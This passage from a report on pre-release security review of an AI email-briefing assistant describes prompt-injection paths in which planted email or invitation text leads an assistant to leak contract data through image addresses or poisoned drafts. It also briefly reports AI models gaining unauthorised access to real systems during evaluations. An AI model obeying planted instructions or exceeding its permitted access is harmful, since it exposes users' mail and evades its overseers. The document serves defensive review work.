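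| Links to the user's own items | Ships | Code builds each link from the item's record. The model cannot write web addresses |
| Draft reply to one thread | Ships | The user asks for it. The model sees only that thread, and code fills in the recipients and removes web addresses and invisible characters |
| Drafts that use other mail or files | Ships switched off | Code checks that every recipient may read every source, and asks the user if not |
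| Sending | Ships switched off | The user approves each message on a full screen, including messages to colleagues |
| Remote images and links written by the model | Removed | Code strips them before anything displays or stores the output |
| Memory that the assistant writes itself | Removed | Users can type preferences on a settings page |
| Deleting mail, changing mail rules, browsing and running code | Removed | The connectors lack the permissions, and the product has no such tools |

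These decisions change the seven routes by which data could leave the original design. Sending is off, and the briefing cannot load outside images or offer links that the model wrote. Drafts no longer contain web addresses for a mail program or background service to fetch, though the team still has to confirm this by placing test addresses in every kind of output. The remaining route is a user sending a draft without noticing what an attacker has put in it. By default, that draft can contain only material from the thread, so it should reveal little that the other participants don't already know. It could reveal more if the thread includes an internal discussion above a customer's message, so the team should test that case.

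Before launch, the testers replace the model's output with forbidden tool calls. If the code carries out even one, the release stops until the team has fixed the code, because a rule in code should block the same call every time. For harms that depend on the model, such as false summaries, the team instead records the attack success rate and the share of ordinary briefings that the assistant completed correctly.

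The record of residual risk for the first release would contain at least these entries:

- A stranger's email can make its own entry in the briefing false or misleading. The user may act on it or miss something important.
- An attacker can influence a draft reply, and the user may send it unchanged.
- The briefing can show a user a file that a colleague shared too widely by mistake.
- If a customer switches on sending, some users will approve harmful messages. In the only experiment cited here, people approved 24.2% of unsafe requests even with the best screen.

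Each entry should state what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the worst outcome the assistant can bring about before a person has to make another decision. It should also give the test evidence, the model version, the name of whoever accepted the risk, and the switch that turns the function off. A new connector, model or kind of output reopens the entry because it can make the earlier evidence out of date.

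## Why are these reviews hard to run inside product organisations?

Meeting the release criteria for the briefing assistant means removing or switching off functions that some users would want. To do that, a company has to bring the right people into a review, agree on which threats matter, and then give up something it had planned to ship. Studies of software teams have found problems at each stage, though they mostly cover ordinary products and small numbers of people. For AI assistants, the evidence is mainly published flaws, which show how a product failed but are only weak evidence of what happened inside the company before release.

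### Threat modelling in ordinary software teams

*Challenges and Experiences with Applying Microsoft Threat Modeling in Agile Development Projects* (Cruzes, Jaatun and colleagues, 2018) gives one of the most detailed accounts of threat-modelling sessions. The researchers observed eight sessions, most of them one to two hours long, at a company with fewer than 100 employees in Norway, Poland and Finland that makes fleet-management, travel-planning and ticketing software. None of the company's five product teams had done threat modelling before. The researchers ran the meetings themselves, and in each team a "security champion", a developer with a particular interest in security, usually drew the diagram and wrote up the results.

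The teams worked in short development cycles, so even a one-hour meeting felt like a lot of time. Some spent more than ten hours on the data-flow diagram and felt that this took time away from development. The meetings covered much less of each diagram than the researchers had expected, and ended after two or three sessions per team. Afterwards, most teams did not help document the threats, and the researchers sometimes had to ask the champions many times to write up the risks. Team members were also unsure when they would find time to deal with threats in parts of the product they considered finished.

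Some of the 21 difficulties in the study concern the quality of the analysis. Developers doubted that the diagram matched the software, especially when the software contained a lot of old code. A team that had a good design and found no threats could conclude that it no longer needed to worry about security.

The study covered one small company with little security expertise, and the researchers both ran the sessions and studied them. The products were already in maintenance, so the study can't show what happens when a launch date is two weeks away.

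Another Norwegian study, *Threat modelling and agile software development* (2019), describes practice in four organisations. *Adopting threat modelling in agile software development projects* (2022), by Bernsmed, Cruzes and colleagues, combines observations of five teams in one organisation, interviews with eight people in four organisations, a survey of 45 students, and interviews with seven teams in one organisation. The first two parts appear to be the 2018 and 2019 studies, so they aren't separate evidence, and the students were not preparing a product for release. Mbaka and Tuma summarise interviews in four organisations, probably the same ones, where staff described several obstacles but agreed that threat analysis makes a product more secure.

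Large organisations have similar trouble following up after the meeting. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024), in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewed 13 practitioners at seven organisations, each with thousands of employees. Development teams were usually left to act on the results, and how well that worked depended partly on the product owner's priorities. Managers rarely attended the sessions. Two participants thought incident responders, who know which attacks actually occur, would be particularly useful there, but the responders seldom had time to attend.

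Everyone interviewed for the Dutch study had a security role, so it doesn't include product managers' views. The government agency that sponsored the work also supplied the contacts. The interviews ended in February 2023, before Microsoft announced Microsoft 365 Copilot.

Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025), in *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, interviewed 19 specialists from twelve German companies about secure development in general. The complexity of security came up most often, with 12 mentions, followed by constant change with eight, high costs with seven and conflicts over priorities with five. One manager said customers never refuse security outright, but "features are given higher priority" when someone has to choose. The researchers found some of the participants through their own contacts. The number of mentions also doesn't measure how much an obstacle slows anyone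 down. A shortage of experts, for example, had only three mentions but came up indirectly in other interviews.

### Long lists and vague threats

A team can hold every meeting and still produce a poor list of threats. In *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) gave two teams of automotive experts, seven people in all, the same system to analyse, a mobile app that updates the software in a vehicle's control units. Each team had up to six hours.

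One team used ordinary STRIDE, working through the diagram element by element and ranking the threats at the end. The other used eSTRIDE, a variant in which the team first marks the most important assets and then follows them through the diagram.

| Threats reported | STRIDE, ranked last | eSTRIDE, assets first |
|---|---|---|
| High priority | 4 | 8 |
| Medium priority | 2 | 1 |
| Low priority | 6 | 4 |
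| Too vague to assess | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 13 |

The STRIDE team finished about an hour early but missed four high-priority threats that the eSTRIDE team found. For one threat, the STRIDE team wrote "We can lose the credentials. The phone can be hacked," while the eSTRIDE team worked out how an attacker might do it. The STRIDE team also left notes such as "Repudiation is not a problem" where it had looked and found nothing. Its report was the longer of the two, so a manager judging them by length would have preferred it despite the missed threats.

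With so few people, the difference may come from the teams rather than the methods. The eSTRIDE team had one extra member, who was a trainee. Some of the researchers had also invented eSTRIDE. Tuma and colleagues later extended the study to a second automotive company, bringing the total to 15 participants, and again found that eSTRIDE produced twice as many high-priority threats. Security expertise had only a small effect on the results.

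Starting with the important assets would probably suit the briefing assistant, because the mailbox is an obvious place to begin. But eSTRIDE saves time partly by skipping threats that the team assumes an existing protection covers. A team that assumed its injection classifier worked could skip the boundary it most needs to examine, where a stranger's text reaches the model.

### Nobody owns the whole attack path

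At a large company, separate teams might build the mail service, the calendar, the model, the assistant and the display. In one possible attack, an email or invitation leads the assistant to put part of a contract into the web address of an image, and a permitted service passes on the resulting request. The table lists a check each team might plausibly run and its result during this attack.

| Team | Check | Result |
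|---|---|---|
| Mail | May this sender deliver a message? | Yes |
| Calendar | May this organiser send an invitation? | Yes |
| Assistant | May this user read the contract? | Yes |
| Model | Does the new model resist planted instructions better than the old one? | Yes |
| Display | Does the image come from a permitted site? | Yes |

Each team could truthfully report that its part works, and the published flaws fit this pattern. EchoLeak ended in a Teams service, SearchLeak in Bing's image search and ChatMate in the cloud software beneath a sandbox. It is reasonable to infer that no one had reviewed those paths from end to end, though someone at Microsoft may have traced a whole path and accepted the risk. Most of the finders were outsiders who could test the product but could not see who had approved it.

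Cruzes and colleagues set up a special meeting to look for threats that one product could create for another. They had trouble choosing a model to analyse, deciding who should represent each product and persuading people to come, and they never found a satisfactory solution. The company had fewer than 100 people, and such a meeting is unlikely to be easier at one with thousands of developers.

Secrecy between departments also makes these reviews harder. An architect told Mattukat and colleagues about a customer whose need-to-know policy kept teams from sharing good practice. A small company building on another company's mail service can't bring everyone together for a review, because half of the people it needs work for the provider.

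Divided ownership also means that one team does the work of a repair while another benefits. For example, blocking the last step of SearchLeak in Bing would have required Bing's developers to restrict an image service to protect Copilot users. No study cited here measures how often this stalls repairs, but a team with its own deadlines has little reason to hurry.

### Approval goes out of date

A review covers a particular combination of model, tools and connectors, any of which may change the following month. CoSnitch showed that a new connector can widen the reach of an existing attack. Anthropic's browser tests found very different attack success rates for two of its models. A product team could switch between two such models by editing one line of configuration, without adding a feature that would prompt a new review.

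These examples show that the risk can change after approval, but studies of ordinary software give some reason to doubt that companies usually repeat the review. The teams that Cruzes and colleagues observed expected to do threat modelling once and then perhaps again in a year. They had no plan for keeping their diagrams up to date, and the researchers could not tell them how often to repeat the exercise.

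Repeating the whole exercise for every change would take a lot of staff time. Tuma and Mbaka (2022) point out in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* that threat analysis requires much manual work, needs both security and product experts, and has proved difficult to automate fully. Some changes that affect the briefing assistant will also come from outside the team. If the file service starts fetching links to build previews, the assistant gains an outbound channel even though nobody has changed its code.

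### Findings that nobody can simply fix

When a reviewer finds that a filter misses one link format, a developer can correct the filter and close the report. But if the reviewer finds that the assistant reads strangers' emails in the same context as the company's contracts, the fix removes the product's ability to connect the two. Such restrictions can make an assistant less useful, as the SPA experiments showed. Product managers may resist these findings for that reason, but this is an inference, because the studies of threat modelling did not examine AI products.

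Ordinary planning methods already have trouble with security work. Cruzes and colleagues discuss Türpe and Poller's analysis of Scrum, a common way of organising development in short cycles. A Scrum team can fix security problems as people report them, but this rarely improves security much. It can require all work to be secure before it counts as finished, but that is hard to verify. Or it can add security tasks to the list of planned work, where they compete with features. A finding about the briefing assistant may even require the team to remove a feature it has already built.

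Developers also struggle to reproduce faults that appear only in some runs. Suppose a tester reports an email that hijacks the assistant 1% of the time. If runs are independent, a developer who tries it 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it work even once, and may close the report. Proving a repair takes longer still. To be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1%, the developer needs n clean runs, where:

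0.99ⁿ < 0.05

If an attack succeeds in 1% of independent attempts, a team must run it at least 299 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed once. A change to the model could alter that rate, so the team has to keep the test and rerun it. Published attack success rates confirm that success varies between attempts, but the studies cited here don't document how product teams handle reports of such attacks.

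### Launch dates and what companies can count

A product manager can count the people who open the briefing each morning and estimate how many minutes it saves them, but harms are much harder to count. Victims may not notice a theft, so a dashboard could show zero reported thefts even if thefts had occurred. Successful prevention is also nearly invisible. Verreydt and colleagues found that when an analysis uncovers no problems, the report is often minimal, and the people who asked for it may feel they wasted their money.

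First-hand accounts suggest that lack of time is often a bigger obstacle than hostility. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (Lin, Ghebremichael and colleagues, 2025) reports a discussion among 18 practitioners from 17 organisations about the security of software supply chains, the outside components and tools that go into a product. Some participants said that company leaders recognise that security matters but underestimate the work involved. One said that when teams failed to adopt agreed practices, it was almost always because the business had not given them time. After managers required someone from the business side to be present for these decisions, completion reportedly rose from 40% to 90%. This is one person's recollection, and it concerns a different kind of security work from pre-release threat modelling.

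Customers can also discourage security work. Cruzes and colleagues summarise earlier research with student projects in which customers told some groups to drop security considerations and concentrate on functions.

Competition probably adds pressure, though none of these studies measures it. If the briefing assistant launches three months late, its maker loses sales to a rival, whereas much of the harm from a mail leak falls on customers and the people who write to them. A company that weighs only its own losses will therefore tend to review too little, unless it expects a leak to drive away customers or lead to lawsuits or fines.

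*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, is one of the closest first-hand accounts from staff who test AI products. Its lessons include that harms such as biased or offensive output are common but difficult to measure, and that securing AI systems is never finished. Both make launch decisions harder, because the people making them want a measure of the harm and a date when the security work will be done. However, the paper is about finding flaws and gives little insight into how Microsoft decides whether a product may ship with them.

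### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

How a company classifies a finding affects who has to deal with it. A vulnerability usually gets a severity rating, an owner and a deadline. The same finding may get none of these if the company calls it a "known limitation of the model", even if it could let a malicious email empty a user's mailbox.

Vendors have good reason to be selective about which injections get their own report. Every current model sometimes follows instructions in the text it reads, so a successful injection doesn't necessarily point to a particular defect. Opening a separate report for every rewording of the same attack would also make it harder to find the reports that need a design change.

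The harm a prompt injection can do depends on what the surrounding product allows, as well as on the model. EchoLeak received a public vulnerability identifier and CoSnitch a high severity score, and in both cases Microsoft could change the product without making the model immune to planted instructions.

Reports get stuck on borderline cases. In October 2025, BleepingComputer reported that the security company FireTail had found a way to hide text in emails and calendar invitations so that Gemini would receive it but the user could not see it. Google declined to treat this as a security bug, saying that an attacker could exploit it only through social engineering, which means manipulating people. That reasoning fits the briefing assistant poorly. It suits a chatbot whose user pastes in a suspicious message, but the assistant reads the invitation without anyone having to persuade the user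 to do anything unusual.

A company's public description of a flaw may also differ from how seriously the company treats it. Google called the techniques in the Gemini invitation study "theoretical" and still added defences. A reviewer inside the company would have needed to know which response reflected its priorities.

### Microsoft Recall

In early May 2024, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that if security conflicted with another priority, "your answer is clear: Do security." In the memo, which Microsoft published, he said that new features, among other things, might have to wait. On 20 May the company announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen so they can search for anything they have seen. Microsoft planned to launch it on a new line of computers on 18 June.

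Recall would have gathered the contents of emails, documents and chats into one searchable store, though it is not a mail assistant and the main objection to it did not involve prompt injection. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who used to work at Microsoft, examined an early version and warned that malware running on the computer could read the text Recall had extracted from the screen.

On 7 June Microsoft announced that Recall would be off by default and that users would have to pass a face, fingerprint or PIN check before searching it. Less than a week later it dropped Recall from the June launch. In September it described a redesign that encrypted Recall's data and processed it in an isolated environment. Microsoft began general release in April 2025, about ten months late.

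The announcements of Recall, the criticism of it and the changes to its design are public, but the conclusions of Microsoft's internal review before May 2024 are not. The reviewers may have missed the problem, or they may have raised it and been overruled. They may also have reasoned that Recall added little risk because software running with the user's permissions could already read most of the user's files.

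Leaving Recall off by default required no new technology, so Microsoft could have made that choice before the announcement. The isolated processing clearly needed more work. Microsoft said in its September account that its own security testers had spent months reviewing and attacking Recall, and that an outside company had also assessed it. This supports the redesigned version, but we can't tell from it whether anyone had the authority to stop the original one.

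The launch was tied to new computers, so schedule pressure is a plausible cause, although no published document establishes it. Nadella's instruction was not enough by itself, because employees can follow it only after someone has recognised that a feature conflicts with security, and a team that considers its design safe will not recognise one.

### The product side's case

Product managers object that heavy reviews delay useful features. Cruzes and colleagues partly support them in the Norwegian study, accepting that extra security work can slow the delivery of features. If a six-person team held three two-hour meetings and one member spent ten more hours on the diagram, the review would take 46 hours of staff time, not counting the time to write up findings or fix problems. That is a significant amount of time for a small team, but modest next to Recall's ten-month delay. The company in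 the study saw enough benefit to continue with threat modelling. None of the studies measured how long a review delayed a release.

Some evidence also supports the complaint that these reviews produce long lists of unlikely threats. In the first automotive experiment, 15 of the STRIDE team's entries, more than half, were too vague to assess, and 13 of those were low priority. But neither team reported a threat that was definitely wrong, and the eSTRIDE team's list was half as long with twice as many serious threats, so the result supports changing the method more than it supports cancelling the review.

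Security staff also object to the paperwork. Participants in the Dutch study worried that compulsory threat modelling would become a box-ticking exercise, and one predicted that people would stop writing things down. At the supply-chain meeting, practitioners described companies that did just enough to comply. One trick was to leave a product's version number unchanged, because a release from before a certain date did not need a security declaration. An architect at a German financial company told Mattukat and colleagues that the company's 2,000 pages of security guidelines left little room for creativity.

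Practitioners generally believe that threat modelling makes products more secure, and the experiments measure how many threats teams find, but none of these studies compares how many flaws reach users with and without a review. A product manager could reasonably ask for that comparison, and the security team couldn't provide it from this research.

*A Guide to Threat Modelling for Developers* recommends short, frequent sessions on the thinnest possible slice of the system, usually whatever the team is working on at the time. Many product teams would accept this compromise because it avoids exhaustive documents and fits the way they already work. For the briefing assistant, however, a slice can be too thin. The team might finish a session about adding images to the briefing within an hour and never discuss how a stranger's email can influence the address an image comes from.

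## Which arrangements make a review effective?

A review of the briefing assistant can fit into four short meetings if the reviewers trace a stranger's email through the whole product, not just the feature a developer is building that week. The arrangement proposed below is based on the failures and studies described so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

### Four meetings before a fixed date

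The plan assumes that the launch date cannot move but the list of functions can.

| Meeting | Who attends | What they bring | What they decide | What they write down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design: before coding, 90 minutes | Product manager, lead developer, security reviewer, privacy reviewer | The feature list and the permissions each connector would need | Which functions to build, and which of them combine strangers' text, private data and the ability to act | A data-flow diagram with every data source and outbound channel |
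| Threats: once the diagram exists, two hours | Product manager, lead developer, security reviewer, the developers of the connectors and the display | The diagram and samples of what each connector returns | Which threats to reduce, remove or accept | One line per threat, with its path, rating, decision and owner |
| Test results: three weeks before launch, one hour | Product manager, lead developer, security reviewer, tester | Attack results and the share of briefings completed correctly | Which functions to repair, switch off or drop | The results, with the model version |
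| Release: one week before launch, 30 minutes | Product manager, security reviewer, privacy reviewer, release owner | The record of residual risk and the data protection impact assessment | Whether each function ships | A signed decision for each function |

These meetings take 22 hours of staff time in total. Preparation, testing and repairs are extra, and testing will probably take longer than the meetings.

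The security reviewer should be someone who did not build the assistant, because its developers are likely to share the assumptions behind it. If another company runs the mail service, that company's developers won't attend the review, so the team has to test how the service behaves.

The product manager attends every meeting because security decisions often fail for lack of time, which the product manager controls. A practitioner quoted by Lin and colleagues suggested opening such meetings with what the team will commit to and closing them by asking whether everyone supports it. For the briefing assistant, the threats meeting should not end until every threat has an owner.

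Three weeks is enough to switch off a function and repeat the tests, but not to redesign how the assistant handles mail from outsiders, so the team has to settle that in the design meeting.

### Who may refuse the launch

The product manager should not have the final say, because they answer for a delay while a leak mostly harms other people. The security reviewer should not have an unlimited veto either, because they lose little when a useful feature is blocked.

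A workable compromise is to let the security reviewer refuse any single function. The product manager can appeal to the release owner, a named executive who answers for both the product's sales and its security incidents. A release owner who overrules the reviewer must sign a written reason. Nobody can waive a failed test in which the code carried out a forbidden tool call.

It is also easier for a reviewer to refuse one function than the whole product. If the reviewer blocks sending, the team loses one feature and can still launch the briefing on time. Reviewers who can only block the whole launch will hesitate to do so over one feature.

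None of the studies cited here compares companies by who can stop a release. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who report a discussion of US government rules that required a supplier's chief executive to attest that the company developed its software securely. Some participants valued this because it brought security to the attention of the company's leaders. Others pointed out that the executive attested only to the best of their knowledge. Some also disliked the yes-or-no form, which left no room to admit a shortfall and commit to fixing it. Deciding on each function separately avoids that problem, because the company can record that it will release the briefing function but not the sending function.

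One participant also suggested that companies base executives' pay partly on security. That might help if a release owner's bonus otherwise depended only on launching, but nobody at the meeting offered results to support the suggestion.

### Changes that reopen the review

Approval covers the product as the team tested it. Five kinds of change should reopen the review, though usually only for the affected paths.

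| Change | Why the approval no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New data source, such as chat | More people can put text before the model, and a hijacked assistant can read more | The inventory for that source, and attacks through it |
| New tool, such as document creation | A hijacked assistant can do something new | Tests with forbidden tool calls |
| New outbound channel, such as link previews | Data may leave by a route that no control covers | The trace of every kind of output |
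| Changed default, such as sending switched on for everyone | A risk that a few customers chose now applies to all of them | The decision on residual risk |
| Replaced model | The measured attack success rates belong to a different model | All attack tests, and the share of briefings completed |

These changes follow the product's release schedule, so a yearly review misses them. If the team reviews the assistant in January and adds a chat connector in February, the connector runs for eleven months before anyone examines it. If changes are equally likely at any time of year, the average wait is six months with a yearly review and about six and a half weeks with a quarterly one. A scheduled meeting can also take staff time when nothing has changed.

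Code can detect most of the changes that should trigger a review, because connector permissions, available tools, permitted sites, default settings and the model version are usually set in configuration files. The team can set its build system to reject a change to any of these files unless the developer links it to a review. The lead developer and the security reviewer might need only half an hour to review a small change.

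This check cannot detect a new attack technique or a change that another company makes to its own service, such as a file store that starts fetching links. The team should therefore keep a short monthly check to repeat the attack tests, look for unexplained requests from the product's output and read about newly published flaws.

### Evidence for the usual remedies

Companies can bring more security knowledge into a review in several ways, but most of the evidence for them is practitioner opinion. Mattukat and colleagues, who interviewed specialists at German companies, call for studies of whether particular measures work.

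One manager in those interviews said that nobody at his company was a security expert and that it would probably be good to have a full-time one inside the team. The company had more than 1,000 employees, so this gap isn't limited to start-ups. But he didn't have such a specialist, so his comment isn't evidence of how well one works. Expertise also made little difference in the small car-industry experiments.

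Trained volunteers cost less than specialists, but they already have another job. This may be why Cruzes and colleagues sometimes had to chase the security champions for written results. Mattukat and colleagues report that employees who take on security work without the right training usually become severely overworked and have less time for their original jobs. One manager said a developer "cannot do everything on the side as a secondary activity". These findings suggest that a team relying on a volunteer should take other work off that person before the threats meeting, though they don't show whether volunteers reduce the number of flaws.

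With a shared threat library, a team does not have to remember every known attack. Mbaka and Tuma note that practitioners may turn to catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public collection of attack techniques, when they check whether a threat is realistic. No study cited here measures whether a library improves a review, but the Copilot flaws suggest how a library could help. After EchoLeak, a single entry about permitted services that fetch outside addresses would have prompted reviewers to check Bing as well as Teams. A library is less likely to include threats that arise from the team's own combination of features.

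Outside testers have the strongest record, since they found most of the published flaws described here in running products. That record doesn't show how many flaws they missed or how many the companies' own staff had already fixed. Testing can cause harm if the test environment is badly set up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, in an outside organisation's environment that had internet access by mistake. Testers of the briefing assistant should use invented mailboxes, and someone should confirm before each run that the assistant cannot email real people.

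Language models can draft a threat list in minutes. Lin and colleagues report on a meeting where one participant mentioned success in using them for threat modelling but gave no figures. Mbaka and Tuma provide figures for a related task, in which people judged threats that someone else had listed.

In one study, 41 master's students received ten real threats and ten false ones, spread over two software scenarios. Some also received a data-flow diagram, advice from GPT-3.5, or both.

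| Help the students received | Real threats accepted, out of 10 | False threats accepted, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Language model | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and language model | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with a language model accepted more threats, both real and false, and all of them took the model's first piece of advice. In the group that had both aids, almost half of the accepted threats were false. The groups were small and mostly inexperienced, and current models are far better than GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence of how accurate a model's advice would be today. Accepting the first answer could still be a problem with a better model. The team can reduce this risk by writing its own list first, then asking a model what is missing, and keeping a suggestion only if someone can trace its path on the diagram.

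Several practitioners told Lin and colleagues that they preferred to introduce these remedies in small steps, with each team choosing one to three improvements a quarter. One recommended starting with a team that already wants to work this way, but warned that the approach works less well where a company outsources much of its development.

### Moving engineers to security work

Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in 2026, as part of a company-wide push that began in early April. The push started before the July investigation that uncovered the evaluation incidents, although Anthropic disclosed the transfer on 31 August in the same post as its response to them. Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defences.

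Some researchers moved too, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Completed work included blocking outbound traffic from computing clusters by default and reducing the number of accounts with standing access to customer data.

The push missed evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. A review of the briefing assistant could have the same gap if its diagram showed only the services the company owns. After discovering the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It resumed them once partners had new rules, which include checking isolation before every evaluation.

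In April, Anthropic froze changes to its production training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and required each repaired one to pass a new check before using it again. Human reviewers still sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A product team can guard against this by recording who dismissed a finding and why.

This is one company's account of its own work, and it includes no estimate of how many flaws the transfer prevented. Few companies could pause work on most of their new features for months, but a smaller team could copy the exit criteria, for example by keeping two developers on outbound channels until every forbidden tool call fails.

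### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

Law can give a reviewer support that a company's own rules may not. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which include software. Article 13 requires manufacturers to assess a product's cybersecurity risks and take the results into account at every stage from planning to maintenance.

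Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but duties to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents began on 11 September 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026), a company has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 to send a full notification, even for products already on the market. Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

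CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that a vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence of real attacks. A flaw like EchoLeak, which no attacker is known to have used, would not meet that definition.

Whether the Act covers the briefing assistant depends mainly on how users get it. The European Commission published guidance on this in July 2026, which Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarises. The table applies that guidance and the Act's own explanations to versions of the product.

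| Version or component | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| App that users install on a phone or computer | Yes |
| Browser extension | Yes |
| The maker's own cloud service, if the app needs it for one of its functions | Yes, as part of the app |
| Website that users open only in a browser | No, unless it supports a covered product |
| Another company's mail service, developed independently of the assistant's maker | Not as part of the assistant |
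| Assistant that a company builds only for its own staff | No |

Running the cloud service on rented servers doesn't take it outside the Act. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* notes that coverage depends on who designed and developed the software, or had it developed, not on who operates it. Strangers' emails reach the app through the independent mail service, so the maker's risk assessment must also cover them, even if that service isn't part of the product under the Act.

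Other laws may still set security requirements for a browser-only assistant. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) names NIS2, a European directive that covers many digital services, and DORA, which covers technology in finance.

For covered products, the guidance limits what a release owner can accept. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that a manufacturer must judge risk against the level of security the law requires, not its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs. If the available measures cannot deal with a risk adequately, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design or functions, and an executive's signature on the residual-risk record would not be enough by itself.

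The guidance also supports reviewing a product again when it changes. An update that materially alters data flows or adds an interface outsiders can reach may be a "substantial modification" if the original risk assessment did not foresee it. Adding chat or code execution could qualify. A product modified this way legally counts as new, though the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on unaffected parts. Manufacturers must also test products regularly during their support period, and Orrick reports that repeating the same tests is not enough, because new threats may require new ones.

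The Act is a limited check on the company. A briefing assistant would probably fall into the default category, in which manufacturers certify their own products. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, a version launched before December 2027 is exempt from the main duties until the maker substantially modifies it. Even then, Orrick says, the maker does not have to bring the whole product into compliance. The Commission's guidance is not legally binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

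### What customers can demand

Customers don't have to wait for the Act or settle for its minimum. The Act itself says that any public or private organisation can set stricter requirements for the products it buys. Before connecting its employees' mailboxes to the briefing assistant, a company could ask for:

- the data-flow diagram, with every data source and outbound channel
- attack success rates, with the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt
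- notice before the vendor changes a default, adds a connector or replaces the model
- proof that disconnecting a mailbox also deletes the vendor's copies of its contents
- permission to attack a trial account with its own testers

Reviewers may learn little from paperwork alone. Lin and colleagues report problems with software bills of materials, which list the components in a product. Some suppliers disliked questions about these lists or made the software look cleaner in them than it was, and different tools could produce different lists for the same product. Other participants thought the real benefit came from talking to the supplier, because that showed how it responds to security questions.

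A vendor can make a document look good more easily than it can a trial account. The customer can send the trial account a harmless email containing a test instruction and a unique web address, ask the assistant for the morning briefing, and check whether anything contacts that address. A large customer can make the purchase depend on the result. A small customer may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, but it can still run the test on its own account if those terms allow it, and leave the mailbox disconnected if the assistant fails.
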